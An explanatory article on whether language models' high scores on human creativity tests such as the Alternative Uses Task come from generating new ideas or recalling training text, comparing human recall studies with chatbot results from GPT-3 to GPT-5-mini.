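# Do language models' scores on human creativity tests reflect new ideas or recall of training text?

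## The tests, and what recall and generation would mean

Creativity tests are short exercises that psychologists use to estimate how readily a person comes up with new ideas. The oldest still in use date from the 1950s and 1960s, and most require little more than words, such as uses for a brick or the one word that links three others. Since 2022, researchers have given these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in what they believed was the first systematic psychological assessment of a large language model's creativity. Newer models score as well as or better than the average person on several of the tests. They may be combining knowledge in ways nobody has written down, or repeating answers and patterns common in the text they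 learned from.

Psychologists mostly call an idea creative if it is both new and valuable. This view is so widely accepted that they call it the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, give the examples of an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. They propose multiplying the two qualities, in the simplest case as $C = \sqrt{O \times U}$ for originality $O$ and usefulness $U$, so the score is zero if either is zero. The tests below measure originality far more carefully than usefulness, and some ignore usefulness.

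### Four tests

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), test-takers list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object. The task is derived from a test that the psychologist J. P. Guilford and colleagues designed in 1954 to measure "flexibility of thinking". The version now on sale, Mind Garden's *Alternate Uses*, still includes the item "BRICK (used for building)", for which test-takers list up to six other uses, such as "paperweight". Researchers today usually allow two or three minutes per object and treat the task as a measure of divergent thinking, the production of many varied answers to a question with no single right answer.

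The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible, rather than ideas about an object. A program scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) gave the task to 8,914 people in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. A list with "hippo", "jumper", "machinery", "prickle", "tickets", "tomato" and "violin" scored very high, while a list of body parts scored near the bottom. They designed the task as a quick measure of verbal divergent thinking, on the theory that creative people reach remote associations more easily or are better at holding back the obvious ones.

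In the Remote Associates Test (RAT), the test-taker sees three words and must find a fourth that links them. For "fish", "mine" and "rush", the answer is "gold". *A Spiking Neuron Model of Word Associations for the Remote Associates Test* explains that the first associations that come to mind, such as "water", "coal" and "hour", don't help. The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick built the test in the early 1960s on the idea that unusual associations occur to creative people almost as readily as usual ones. Each of its 30 items has one correct answer, so most researchers now see it as a test of convergent thinking, the ability to settle on the best solution, though *A Systematic Review of Creativity-Related Studies Applying the Remote Associates Test* calls this controversial. The RAT is also the easiest of the four tests to pass from memory, because its correct answers never change.

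E. Paul Torrance, a former teacher and school counsellor, developed the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (the Torrance test) in the 1960s to find creative potential in children, including those whom schools had dismissed as difficult. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) describes the commercial battery that grew out of this work. It has a figural form, in which people draw, and a verbal form, with six activities in 45 minutes. One verbal activity asks for unusual uses of tin cans, and a possible answer is "a wind chime". Another, "Just Suppose", asks about an improbable situation. Scorers use tables of norms to convert raw scores into percentiles for the test-taker's age or school grade.

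These tests are respected because people's scores correlate with their creative achievements. Torrance tested pupils at two Minneapolis elementary schools, and their scores correlated at .38 to .58 with five measures of creative achievement 22 years later. After 50 years, the scores still correlated with personal achievements but not with public ones. There is no comparable evidence for language models' scores. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) notes that DAT-like tests have not yet been shown to predict how models perform on real creative tasks. The tests are also hard for people partly because they strain working memory, often under time limits. *CREATE* (2026), which introduces a newer test of associative creativity for models, lists large context windows, retrieval tools and parallel generation among the reasons the older tests are comparatively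 easy for models.

### How an answer gets its score

The RAT has an answer key, but for other tests researchers need an originality score, a rating of how unusual an answer is. Often, two or more judges read every answer and rate it, typically from 1 to 5. Stevenson and colleagues had two trained judges rate answers for originality, usefulness and surprise without knowing which came from GPT-3. The judges' agreement on originality was .57, where 1 is perfect, and .78 after the researchers removed invalid and incomplete answers. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, complain that raters in such studies get little guidance on what counts as creative, do not always agree, and tire after scoring thousands of answers.

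A more mechanical way to score originality is by rarity. The Torrance scoring guide lists common responses, and any relevant answer not on the list earns a point for originality. A test-taker who turns an unfinished shape into a flower gets no point for originality, since many people draw flowers. AUT researchers often measure rarity within their own sample, by counting how many other participants gave the same use. An answer's score can change over time as the answer becomes more or less common. Olson and colleagues give the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone, which was a rare answer a decade before they wrote but had since become one of the most common. For the same reason, the Torrance test gets new norms every ten years, and it has separate norms for different cultures.

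Semantic distance replaces judges and lists with arithmetic. A program represents each word or phrase by an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is one minus their cosine similarity:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \cos(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$. The distance is 0 when $a$ and $b$ point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and at most 2. "Hammer" and "nail" occur in similar contexts, so the distance between them is smaller than the distance between "hammer" and "tissue". On the AUT, the program compares the embeddings of the object and the proposed use. On the DAT, it averages the distances between pairs of words on the list.

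The formula is objective but rather crude. Common versions ignore word order, so using a pen to "break a record" scores the same as using it to "record a break", although Olson and colleagues judge the first more original. "Do a collage" and "cut out pieces to glue to a poster for a collage" get different scores even though they express the same idea. The formula can also give irrelevant answers high scores. Beaty and Johnson describe an experiment in which participants were told to give common, creative or random answers. The random answers had the greatest semantic distance, and the creative ones fell in the middle. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) raise the same objection to testing language models with the DAT, arguing that it measures novelty but not whether the words are appropriate to anything.

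Many researchers have therefore moved to trained scoring models. One is Ocsai, available on the website Open Creativity Scoring, a language model further trained on answers that human judges had rated. When tested on more than 27,000 answers from nine studies, its scores correlated with the judges' at up to .81, close to the level of agreement between human judges. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) used a version of Ocsai built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a second scorer, CLAUS, trained on AUT answers in 12 languages. These models predict judges' ratings, so they can be no better than the judges at identifying where an answer came from.

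None of the four methods compares an answer with what the test-taker has read. Suppose someone learned last week that a brick in the toilet cistern saves water. A judge who has never heard of the trick may give it full marks. It may be missing from the list of common answers, the embeddings of "brick" and "use less water per flush" are probably far apart, and a trained scorer will tend to give a score close to the judge's. The answer counts as original although the person only remembered it. Psychologists have always faced this problem, since people also answer partly from memory. STS, the Torrance test's publisher, even recommends the tests because examinees need only reflect on their life experiences. But a language model's training text is far more than one person could read, and an answer that is rare among a few hundred students may be common on the internet.

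The training text may also contain the tests' questions, published answers or scoring rules, which researchers call contamination. When Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the RAT and some classic insight puzzles in 2022, it returned answers that seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals. They list this among their study's limitations but don't say how often it happened. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) nonetheless cites it as evidence that widely available tests are risky to use on models, and *CREATE* likewise warns that models, unlike human participants, have often been trained on the standard items.

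Contamination is narrower than recall because it covers only cases where the test itself appeared in the training text. A model may have learned hundreds of uses for bricks from gardening forums and repair manuals even if its training text never included the AUT. Keeping a question secret prevents contamination, but the model can still recall uses it learned from other sources.

### How a language model produces an answer

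A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For the text so far it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the sampling temperature $T$ is close to zero, it picks the most likely token nearly every time, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. Higher temperatures make less likely tokens more common, so answers become more varied and, at some point, nonsensical. Stevenson and colleagues ran GPT-3 at temperatures between 0.65 and 0.80, and Nakajima and colleagues tried newer models at settings from 0 to 1.5. The numbers $z_i$ come from training, which has two main stages. A base model has only learned to predict text, so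 it continues "Uses for a brick:" roughly as a web page would. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that raters like. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training and alignment (the part of post-training that fits a model to human preferences) make answers more appropriate and less creative. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they can list candidate answers and discard some.

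A language model uses the same calculation to produce memorised lines and new ones, but a memorised line has a very high probability at each step. Unless the model has a search tool, it doesn't look up stored sentences. Recall and generation therefore can't be cleanly separated by mechanism, but researchers can ask how a given answer relates to the training text.

### A scale with four steps

An answer can relate to a model's training text in more than two ways. It can appear there word for word, appear there in other words, follow a familiar pattern that writers have applied to many other objects, or link things that the training text never linked. The brick answers in the table are invented examples, and nobody has checked them against any model's training text.

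| Step | Relation to the training text | Illustration: a use for a brick |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The same words are there, for this object | "Use it as a paperweight." |
| Recall in new words | The same idea is there, for this object, in other words | "Stop your notes blowing away at an outdoor lecture." |
| Template filling | The pattern is there, with other objects in it | "Turn the brick into a planter for a tiny cactus." |
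| New combination | Object and use are there separately, without the link | "Weigh it every morning after a flood to see how fast the cellar is drying." |

An answer's step depends on the training text, so it can't be determined from the answer alone. If a plumber's blog recommends weighing bricks in wet cellars, the last example is recall for any model that learned it from the blog. Originality scores don't follow the steps either. A bizarre use repeated word for word from an obscure forum can score very high, while a link that a model made itself scores low on rarity if half the human sample made it too. Rewording alone can change the semantic distance, as with the collage, so recall in new words may look more creative than the sentence it paraphrases.

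Template filling and new combination are the hardest to tell apart, because every idea fits some pattern if the pattern is broad enough. Weighing a brick to track how a cellar dries, for example, is a case of "use a porous thing to track moisture". A rough check is to replace the brick with another object. The planter answer works almost as well for a boot, a teapot or a tin can, which suggests a template, whereas the cellar answer needs something heavy that soaks up water and releases it slowly. Even with this check, two careful people will sometimes disagree.

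Borrowing old parts does not count against an answer. The philosopher Margaret Boden treats combining old ideas in new ways as one of three kinds of creativity, with the mermaid and the winged horse among her examples. She also separates what is new to its creator from what is new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first. Another philosopher, Maria Kronfeldner, explains that this is because Newton had not copied it from Leibniz. The scale applies the same test to machines, with the training text in place of a person's reading. A combination that counts as new may therefore already appear in someone's notes that never reached the internet. It may also be worthless, since the scale covers only novelty, the first half of the standard definition of creativity.

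Kim and Runco describe an extended version of their formula that includes a term for intentionality. They set this term to zero for anything purely AI-generated, so every such product gets a creativity score of zero, whether it is new or recalled. This is a decision about how to use the word "creative", and it doesn't affect the factual question of whether a use for a brick was already in the training text.

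### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, recall covers the first two steps of the scale, and generation means new combination.

| If a researcher… | Recall predicts | Generation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| picks an object for which no page lists uses | Scores fall, or the answers suit some similar, familiar object | Scores hold up, with uses that depend on the new object's own properties |
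| asks a question that nobody has published | Scores fall below those on equally hard published questions | Scores stay about the same |
| repeats the run many times | The same few answers keep coming back | Fresh answers keep appearing |
| searches the training text | The answer turns up with the object, in the same or other words | Object and use turn up, but never linked |
| trains a model without the topic | Good answers on the topic disappear | Some good answers survive, built from other knowledge |

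Some of these predictions distinguish recall from generation better than others. A model can't have memorised the answer key to an unpublished question, but if the question is about a familiar object, the model can still recall uses for that object from its training text. Repeated answers can suggest recall, but a model at low temperature will also repeat an idea that appears nowhere in its training text. A search for exact runs of words finds verbatim recall but misses reworded recall.

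Template filling is neither recall nor generation, but it can look like generation. A model can take a common pattern, such as making a planter out of an object, and insert the object named in the question. This works for new objects, because people make planters out of nearly anything, and it works even if the question was never published. A search for brick planters might find none, even though a search for planters made from other things would find thousands. A model trained on no pages about bricks would still have the pattern and could fill it in with the word "brick" from the question.

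## How much people remember when they take the same tests

People asked for unusual uses for a car tyre often say "a swing" because they have seen a tyre swing. If much of the human score comes from recall, a model that recalls some of its answers is doing what people do. A fair comparison would test whether models recall more than people, or recall differently.

### Uses people already knew

Psychologists had used the AUT for about fifty years before anyone closely studied how people do it. In *Divergent thinking*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students two minutes each for six objects, including a brick, a shoe and a hanger, and had them think aloud while listing uses. Another 64 students did the task silently. Both groups listed about 27 uses per person, and a judge rated the two groups' uses about equally novel, so thinking aloud doesn't seem to have changed how the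 students worked.

Gilhooly and colleagues identified four strategies from the recordings. The most common was remembering a use. One student, for example, recalled their father using a brick to stop a car from rolling away. Students also started from a property of the object (a pencil is sharp, so it can poke holes), ran through broad purposes such as transport, or mentally took the object apart and found uses for the pieces, such as tying up hair with shoelaces. Memory was on average the first strategy to appear for 39 of the 40 students. Taking objects apart was the best predictor of novel answers. Students who relied more on memory also gave more novel answers once the researchers controlled for the other strategies, perhaps because some of the uses they remembered were little known.

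However, the count of memories depends largely on an assumption. A third of what the students said was uses with no explanation, and the researchers treated all of these as memories. Only 9% of the phrases mentioned a specific memory. A student who invented a use quickly, without describing how, would have counted as remembering it.

In a second experiment, Gilhooly's team had 103 students list uses for a tyre or a barrel for two minutes, then circle the new ones, meaning those they had first thought of during the task and had never come across before, even in films or books. The rest counted as old. Old uses for a tyre included "a swing" and "a crash barrier", and new ones included "a picture frame" and "waist protection". Silvia, Nusbaum and Beaty (2015), in *Old or New?*, repeated the exercise with 143 students, who had three minutes each for a box and a rope. Benedek, Jauk and colleagues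 (2014), in *To create or to recall?*, used the same labels with 35 adults who named uses for 15 objects while in a brain scanner.

| Study | People | Old uses per person | New uses per person | Share old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilhooly and colleagues | 103 | 3.93 (tyre) or 4.18 (barrel) | 2.83 (tyre) or 3.43 (barrel) | 57% |
| Silvia and colleagues | 143 | 4.75 per object | 3.62 per object | 57% |
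| Benedek and colleagues | 35 | 48.34 over 15 objects | 37.02 over 15 objects | 57% |

The close match is partly luck, since the time limits and instructions differed, and Benedek's team left out three people who hadn't produced at least 15 ideas of each kind. The true share of recall may be higher because people who have forgotten where they met an idea will call it new, a risk Benedek and colleagues acknowledge. Some "new" answers also fill in a familiar template. Someone who has seen boots made into planters and suggests a brick planter can honestly say they just thought of it. So 43% is probably an upper limit on the share of these answers that were new combinations.

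New uses scored higher than old ones in all three studies. In the 2007 experiment, a judge rated a sample of 20 new uses an average of 4.80 out of 7 for novelty, and 20 old ones 3.37. Silvia's judges rated new uses about 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale. In the scanner study, the average gap in rated creativity was 1.46 times its standard deviation across people, which is very large.

Yet old answers also add some information about creativity to the human score. Silvia and colleagues found that people whose new uses scored well also tended to have old uses that scored well, with a correlation of .75. Openness to experience, a personality trait linked to creativity, correlated at .40 with the quality of old uses and .30 with that of new ones. Picking an interesting use out of memory seems to draw on some of the same abilities as making one up.

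In brain scans by Benedek's team, regions that support memory, such as the hippocampus, were no more active just before people voiced an old idea than before a new one, though the team had expected them to be. Activity in the left hippocampus rose by 0.14% before both kinds. Activity in part of the left inferior parietal cortex, a region involved in imagining future events, rose by 0.20% before new ideas and 0.07% before old ones. The team concluded that people draw on memory to a similar extent for both, and that this parietal region may help them put the remembered material together in a new way. *Use or Consequences* describes a later study by Benedek and others with the same pattern.

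### Why later answers tend to be more original

People mostly list old uses early. In the tyre and barrel experiment, old uses came between third and fourth on a student's list on average, and new uses came nearly sixth. Originality ratings also tend to rise as the list goes on, which psychologists call the serial order effect.

The usual explanation is that people begin with the answers they remember easily. When those run out, they have to suppress the obvious answers and try something more laborious, such as mentally taking the object apart. In support of this, Gilhooly and colleagues found that students who gave more new uses could also list more words beginning with H, a task that requires considerable mental control. Those who gave more old uses could name more animals, which is closer to plain retrieval. An older explanation, based on Mednick's theory of creativity, is that people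 move from common associations to remote ones, in which case a late and original answer could still be a memory.

The effect is also small. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *"Robust" but Tiny*, analysed 4,752 answers from 202 people and found that an answer's position explained at most 3.5% of the variation in its score under any of three scoring methods. People who showed a strong effect for one object did not reliably show it for another. Barbot and colleagues also describe research in which people thought of ideas alone and then shared them with a group. They shared their best ideas early, perhaps to impress the others, so the order of a list doesn't always match the order in which someone thought of its items.

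Researchers disagree about whether language models show the effect. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, cite three earlier publications as suggesting that they do. But Arora, Sutoski and colleagues (2025), in *How to maximize the creativity of artificial intelligence*, tested nine chatbots on the AUT, with 1,250 answers from each, and found no significant effect of position on originality for any of them. Asking for more ideas also made little difference, except that DeepSeek-V3's answers became more original after two further requests. Arora, Thabane and Sutoski's plan for the experiment called for 50 sessions per chatbot with 25 uses in each. That may be too few to detect an effect as small as those in some human studies, where position explains less than 2% of the variation.

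Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret in a model. A model's earlier answers are part of its input when it writes the next one, so if it avoids repeating itself, it has to move on to less likely answers, which may be rarer memories or new combinations. No change across the list would be just as ambiguous, since a model might recall every answer or construct every one. Models that reason at length before replying can also draft a list and rearrange it, much as the people in the group experiments held back their weaker ideas.

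Researchers can check whether people remembered their answers by asking them to label each one as old or new, and by timing them. In the scanner, old ideas took 6.7 seconds on average and new ones took 8.7. Timing doesn't help with a model, which produces memorised and new lines by the same calculation. A model could also label its answers, but it has no reliable record of its training text, so the labels would be little more than guesses.

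### How people and models move between ideas

Gilhooly (2024), in *AI vs humans in the AUT*, reviewed machines that take the AUT and found that one, OROC, simulated some aspects of human strategies, but most recent attempts were not intended as simulations. Similar scores therefore don't imply that machines and people use similar processes, and some researchers have begun to compare the processes themselves.

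In *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024) measured how often lists of uses for an object jump from one category of use to another. A list that uses a brick to break a window, then a lock, then a nut is persistent, while one that goes from a doll's house to an exercise weight to a coaster is flexible. They collected uses for a brick and a paperclip from 220 students and from 440 runs of eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. A program sorted the answers into categories by their embeddings and counted a jump when an answer was in a different category from the previous answer and also far enough from it in meaning.

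Models and people made about the same number of jumps. Among people, persistent and flexible lists were about equally original, but among models the flexible lists scored higher. Models were also less consistent between objects. Some were persistent with the brick but flexible with the paperclip, and the correlation between the two objects was .22 for models and .42 for people. When asked to name animals, models were far more persistent than people, and two of them listed the animals in alphabetical order.

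Jumps measure how widely a list ranges, but not where its items came from. A model that had memorised a web page of fifty uses for a brick would look very flexible if the page changed category on every line. Nath and colleagues warn that the AUT, and the brick item in particular, is popular enough for contamination to be a concern.

Domanti and colleagues compared the semantic networks of 81 psychology students with those of ChatGPT-4o, which did the same tasks in 81 separate chats. A semantic network is a map of how closely words are connected in memory. The students and the model listed animals, fruit and vegetables, and words they associated with "building" and "notebook", and the researchers linked words that tended to appear on the same lists. In earlier research, more creative people had more flexible networks, with fewer steps between words. The researchers split the students into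 a more original half and a less original half based on their AUT answers for a shoe and a fork.

| | ChatGPT-4o | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps between two words | 4.38 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Average originality, all answers | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Average originality, three best answers | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| Average number of answers | 43.8 | 12.2 | 19.1 |

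ChatGPT-4o had the most rigid network of the three groups, yet its answers were slightly more original than those of the less original students. So the link between flexible networks and original ideas in people did not fully hold for the model. The researchers suggest that the model may search a huge store of information quickly enough to make up for its rigid network, which would be consistent with recall of training text. They also suggest that its sampling settings or the students' lack of motivation could be responsible.

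Over all answers, the model's lead over the less original students was only about 0.03 points. Its lead was larger for the three best answers, but it had over three times as many answers to choose from. The networks are also hard to compare, because the students' networks reflect differences between 81 people, while ChatGPT-4o's reflect differences between 81 runs of one model. If many runs name animals in much the same order, the network may look rigid regardless of which ideas the model can connect.

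*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares models with people's brain activity during the AUT, and describes itself as the first study to do so. A resemblance between models and brain activity can't by itself show whether models recall ideas or generate new ones, because much of the brain activity in Benedek's experiment was common to old and new ideas.

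### The reply that people recombine too

Defenders of machine creativity often reply that human creativity is only recombination too, and research on people supports this. Benedek and colleagues define a new idea as one that joins previously unrelated frames of thought, and their scans suggest that people use memory to produce it. The reply is a good answer to critics who complain that models merely recombine what they have read, because the same complaint would rule out the students' new uses for a tyre.

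Pointing out that people also build their ideas from old parts doesn't answer a critic who says that the model repeats stored answers, because that critic denies that the model combined anything. Suppose a model suggests making a tyre into a picture frame because a craft blog in its training text recommends it. A student who had never heard of the idea and thought of it during the test would have made a connection that the model didn't make.

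People also repeat stored answers on these tests, 57% of the time, so it would be unfair to demand that models never do so. But we can't use the human figure to estimate the share for models, which might be lower than 57% or close to 100%.

A high score doesn't show that a model's ideas are new, even though people's new ideas scored higher than the ones they remembered. Most of the people in these studies were students, who could recall only what they had come across in about twenty years. A model has far more to recall, so it could outscore the average person while recalling a larger share of its answers.

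## Chatbots and unusual uses for common objects

Between 2022 and 2025, language models' scores on the AUT rose from slightly below those of a group of students to above the average person's. The researchers who recorded this rise measured how original the answers seemed but did not trace where the answers came from.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2022, Stevenson and colleagues compared 42 students at the University of Amsterdam with 144 runs of GPT-3. The students had two minutes each to list creative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can, while GPT-3 had to give nine or ten uses per object. To keep the judges from guessing the source, the researchers translated the students' Dutch answers into English and deleted GPT-3's numbering and stock openings such as "Use a fork to". The judges rated the students' answers higher for originality and slightly higher for surprise, but rated GPT-3's answers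 higher for usefulness. The gap in usefulness was about three times the gap in originality. In both groups the more original answers tended to be less useful, so GPT-3 may have scored lower on originality partly because more of its ideas were practical.

One student suggested using tin cans as wallpaper or as a reminder of Andy Warhol. GPT-3's suggestions included a herb garden, a night light, a "mini Zen garden" and a wind chime. The wind chime is also a sample answer to the Torrance test's question about tin cans. GPT-3 could have reproduced that idea from a test manual or a craft website, or generated it without copying it.

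In early 2023, *Artificial muses* (Haase and Hanel, 2023) found no significant difference in average originality between 100 working Americans and five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Copy.ai. Both groups suggested uses for a ball, a fork, trousers, a tyre and a toothbrush. The people had three minutes per object to write down as many ideas as possible. The chatbots were asked "What can you do with" the object, followed by "What else?" up to three times. The result was the same whether the answers were rated by six judges or by the trained scoring model Ocsai. But with only five chatbots, the study could easily have missed a real difference. For trousers, the judges rated people 0.88 standard deviations higher, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

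OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after the judges had finished. Haase and Hanel thought the judges would probably know GPT-4's answers came from a machine, so only Ocsai scored them. On average, 9.4 of the 100 people scored higher than GPT-4, though the number varied widely between objects.

| Object | People ahead of the best early chatbot (judges) | People ahead of the best early chatbot (Ocsai) | People ahead of GPT-4 (Ocsai) |
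|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 42 | 52 | 2 |
| Ball | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Tyre | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Fork | 43 | 24 | 3 |
| Toothbrush | 39 | 65 | 13 |

The true average may be a little above 9.4, because one of the older chatbots beat GPT-4 on the ball, and the 29 people in the last column seem to be those who beat that older chatbot. Ocsai's scores also differed a good deal from the judges' scores for the same answers, most of all on the toothbrush and the fork. Haase and Hanel chose these five objects because Ocsai's scores agreed especially well with human ratings on them, so the disagreement may be worse for other objects.

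*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared people and chatbots under more equal conditions. The researchers gave 256 people 30 seconds per object to think of unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle, and ran ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Copy.ai 11 times each on the same objects. Since people typically gave about three short answers, the researchers told the chatbots how many ideas to give and limited each idea to three words. Six judges, who didn't know that some answers came from machines, gave the chatbots an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people 2.47. When each chatbot was compared with people separately, only GPT-4 scored clearly higher.

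People still gave the top-rated answers for the rope, the pencil and the candle, but they also gave nearly all the worst answers. In 7% of human attempts, even the best answer was rated below 2, usually because it was an ordinary use or made no sense. This never happened with a chatbot. The chatbots still led when the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people, so avoiding bad answers explains only part of their lead.

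In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared 151 people with 151 GPT-4 sessions on uses for a fork and a rope. Each session had to list as many uses as one of the people had. A program, not human judges, scored the answers by semantic distance. GPT-4 averaged 0.84 for the fork and 0.79 for the rope, while people averaged 0.79 and 0.68.

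Some of that lead may come from wording. GPT-4's answers averaged 15.45 words, while people's averaged 3.38. Koivisto and Grassini noticed that adding "DIY" to an answer raised its semantic distance. For example, "DIY cat bed" scored higher than "cat bed" as a use for a box. They deleted the term before scoring. Hubert and colleagues used a different program, which may or may not have the same weakness. They did not score usefulness, and they acknowledge that GPT-4's ideas could be far less feasible than people's.

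### Fourteen models and the human top tenth

A year later, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, testing 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3. They asked each model for 100 uses for each common object in a set (the paper gives the number of objects as sixteen but lists fourteen). Ocsai scored the answers, and the researchers ranked the results against those of the 151 people from the 2024 study. Every model beat the average person. The models' average ranks ranged from the 66th percentile for Gemini Pro to the 78th for GPT-4o.

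Only 3 of 1,061 chatbot results, or 0.28%, scored in the human top 10%. Haase and colleagues conclude that people are about 36 times more likely than chatbots to produce a standout idea. That probably goes too far, because the 1,061 results don't appear to be single ideas. The paper's tables give 56 or 112 results per model, which fits four or eight runs on each of 14 objects. Each result would then be the average score for a list of up to 100 uses.

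Long lists rarely have extreme averages. If the scores of single answers vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ answers has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The people in the benchmark gave about seven uses per object, so chance would make their averages vary nearly four times as much as those of 100-item lists. A model could include several brilliant uses in every list and still almost never reach the top tenth. The benchmark also covers only a fork and a rope, whereas the models listed uses for many other objects, some of which may be easier or harder to score well on.

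The models' results varied too. For a typical model, the best result was about 25 percentile points above the worst, and Haase and colleagues warn that a single run can badly overstate or understate a model's ability. But some of that spread reflects differences between objects, not just chance, because each model's results cover several objects as well as repeated runs. Hubert and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fork and a rope, with 151 runs for each. Its scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both objects, compared with 0.04 among people for the fork and 0.06 for the rope.

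Koivisto and Grassini noticed in their pilot runs that the chatbots repeated some answers from session to session, though in different combinations, so they limited testing to 11 sessions per chatbot. The repeated answers could be recalled from training text, but a model can also repeat an idea of its own.

Instructions also affect scores. In the 2025 study, models ranked at the 71st percentile on average when the prompt asked for creative and unconventional uses, and at the 63rd when it asked for practical ones. Because instructions differed between studies, the results from 2022 to 2025 are harder to read as a record of progress in the models. Stevenson and colleagues tuned their instructions to get the best results from GPT-3, while Haase and Hanel simply asked what one can do with a fork.

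### High scores for familiar ideas

Researchers still use these objects with newer models. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the AUT with a shoe, a button, a key, a pencil and a tyre, to study how to get more varied ideas from them. Researchers' interest has partly shifted from average scores to the variety of the answers.

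In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared 481 lists of uses for a brick or a knife, written by 241 people, with 481 lists of the same lengths from GPT-5-mini. They measured how far each answer lay from clusters of similar answers. Many uses for a brick cluster around building something or weighing something down. Grinding it up to make a dye falls outside these clusters, while stacking bricks for "extreme Jenga" falls between them. On average, the human lists went outside the clusters far more than GPT-5-mini's did, by about 1.3 standard deviations.

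The researchers also tested whether lists that went further afield got higher originality scores from the trained scorer CLAUS. People's lists did, with a standardised slope of .45, but the slope for GPT-5-mini's lists was slightly negative, at −.11. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the brick with one list from each of 66 models, the slope was .66 for people and almost exactly zero for the models.

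A model can get a high originality score for an idea that many other answers share. Moon and colleagues suggest that models vary their wording enough to seem creative while repeating a narrow set of ideas. Recalling common uses or filling common templates could easily explain this repetition. But the clusters contain only answers from the study, so they show which ideas are common among the test-takers, not which were in the training text.

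### Why the scores fit both explanations

When Koivisto and Grassini's study came out in September 2023, Ryan Burnell of the Alan Turing Institute, who had not taken part in it, thought it very plausible that a model "was just drawing on things it's seen in its training data", possibly including the AUT itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023). In that case, he said, the test would measure the model's past knowledge of the task.

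The choice of objects makes this objection hard to dismiss. Haase and Hanel picked objects that creativity researchers commonly use, and the list in the 2025 study came from earlier publications, one of them from 1960. The fork appears in nearly all the comparisons.

The most admired uses for a box included a "cat playhouse", suggested by both ChatGPT-3.5 and one of the people, and a "cat amusement park", suggested by GPT-4 and rated higher. Koivisto and Grassini think GPT-4 may have combined concepts in a more surprising way. But it may instead have come across the phrase on a pet owner's blog, or put "cat" in front of a place where people have fun. A judge who likes the answer will give it the same rating in all three cases.

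Some answers look more like templates. In 2022, GPT-3 suggested turning a tin can into a miniature Zen garden, and in a later study a newer chatbot suggested filling a shoe with sand to make a "Portable Zen Garden". The same idea would work for almost any hollow object. Two examples prove little, but such an answer gets full credit for originality on the AUT each time the judges find it unusual for that object.

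The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 doesn't show whether the answers are new or recalled either. GPT-4 may be better at combining ideas, but it may also have memorized more of its training text, or it may follow the instruction to be creative more closely and produce rarer memorized answers.

Koivisto and Grassini acknowledge that chatbots may "simply retrieve ideas that exist in their database", and that people may do the same. Haase and colleagues found that the 14 models had much more similar scores on the AUT than on the DAT. One explanation they offer is that the AUT is overrepresented in training data, or has influenced how companies tune their models, which would inflate the scores. But averaging over such long lists would also make the AUT scores more similar, so the similarity is weak evidence of contamination.

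Haase and Hanel acknowledge that training text may include both test material and earlier human answers. They argue that because chatbots produce text by predicting likely next words, even exact answers in the training text "would not necessarily" turn up in the output. This is true, but a model also produces memorised answers by predicting likely next words, and it can reword them. Their argument shows that copying isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show how often copying happens.

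### Published answers and trained scorers

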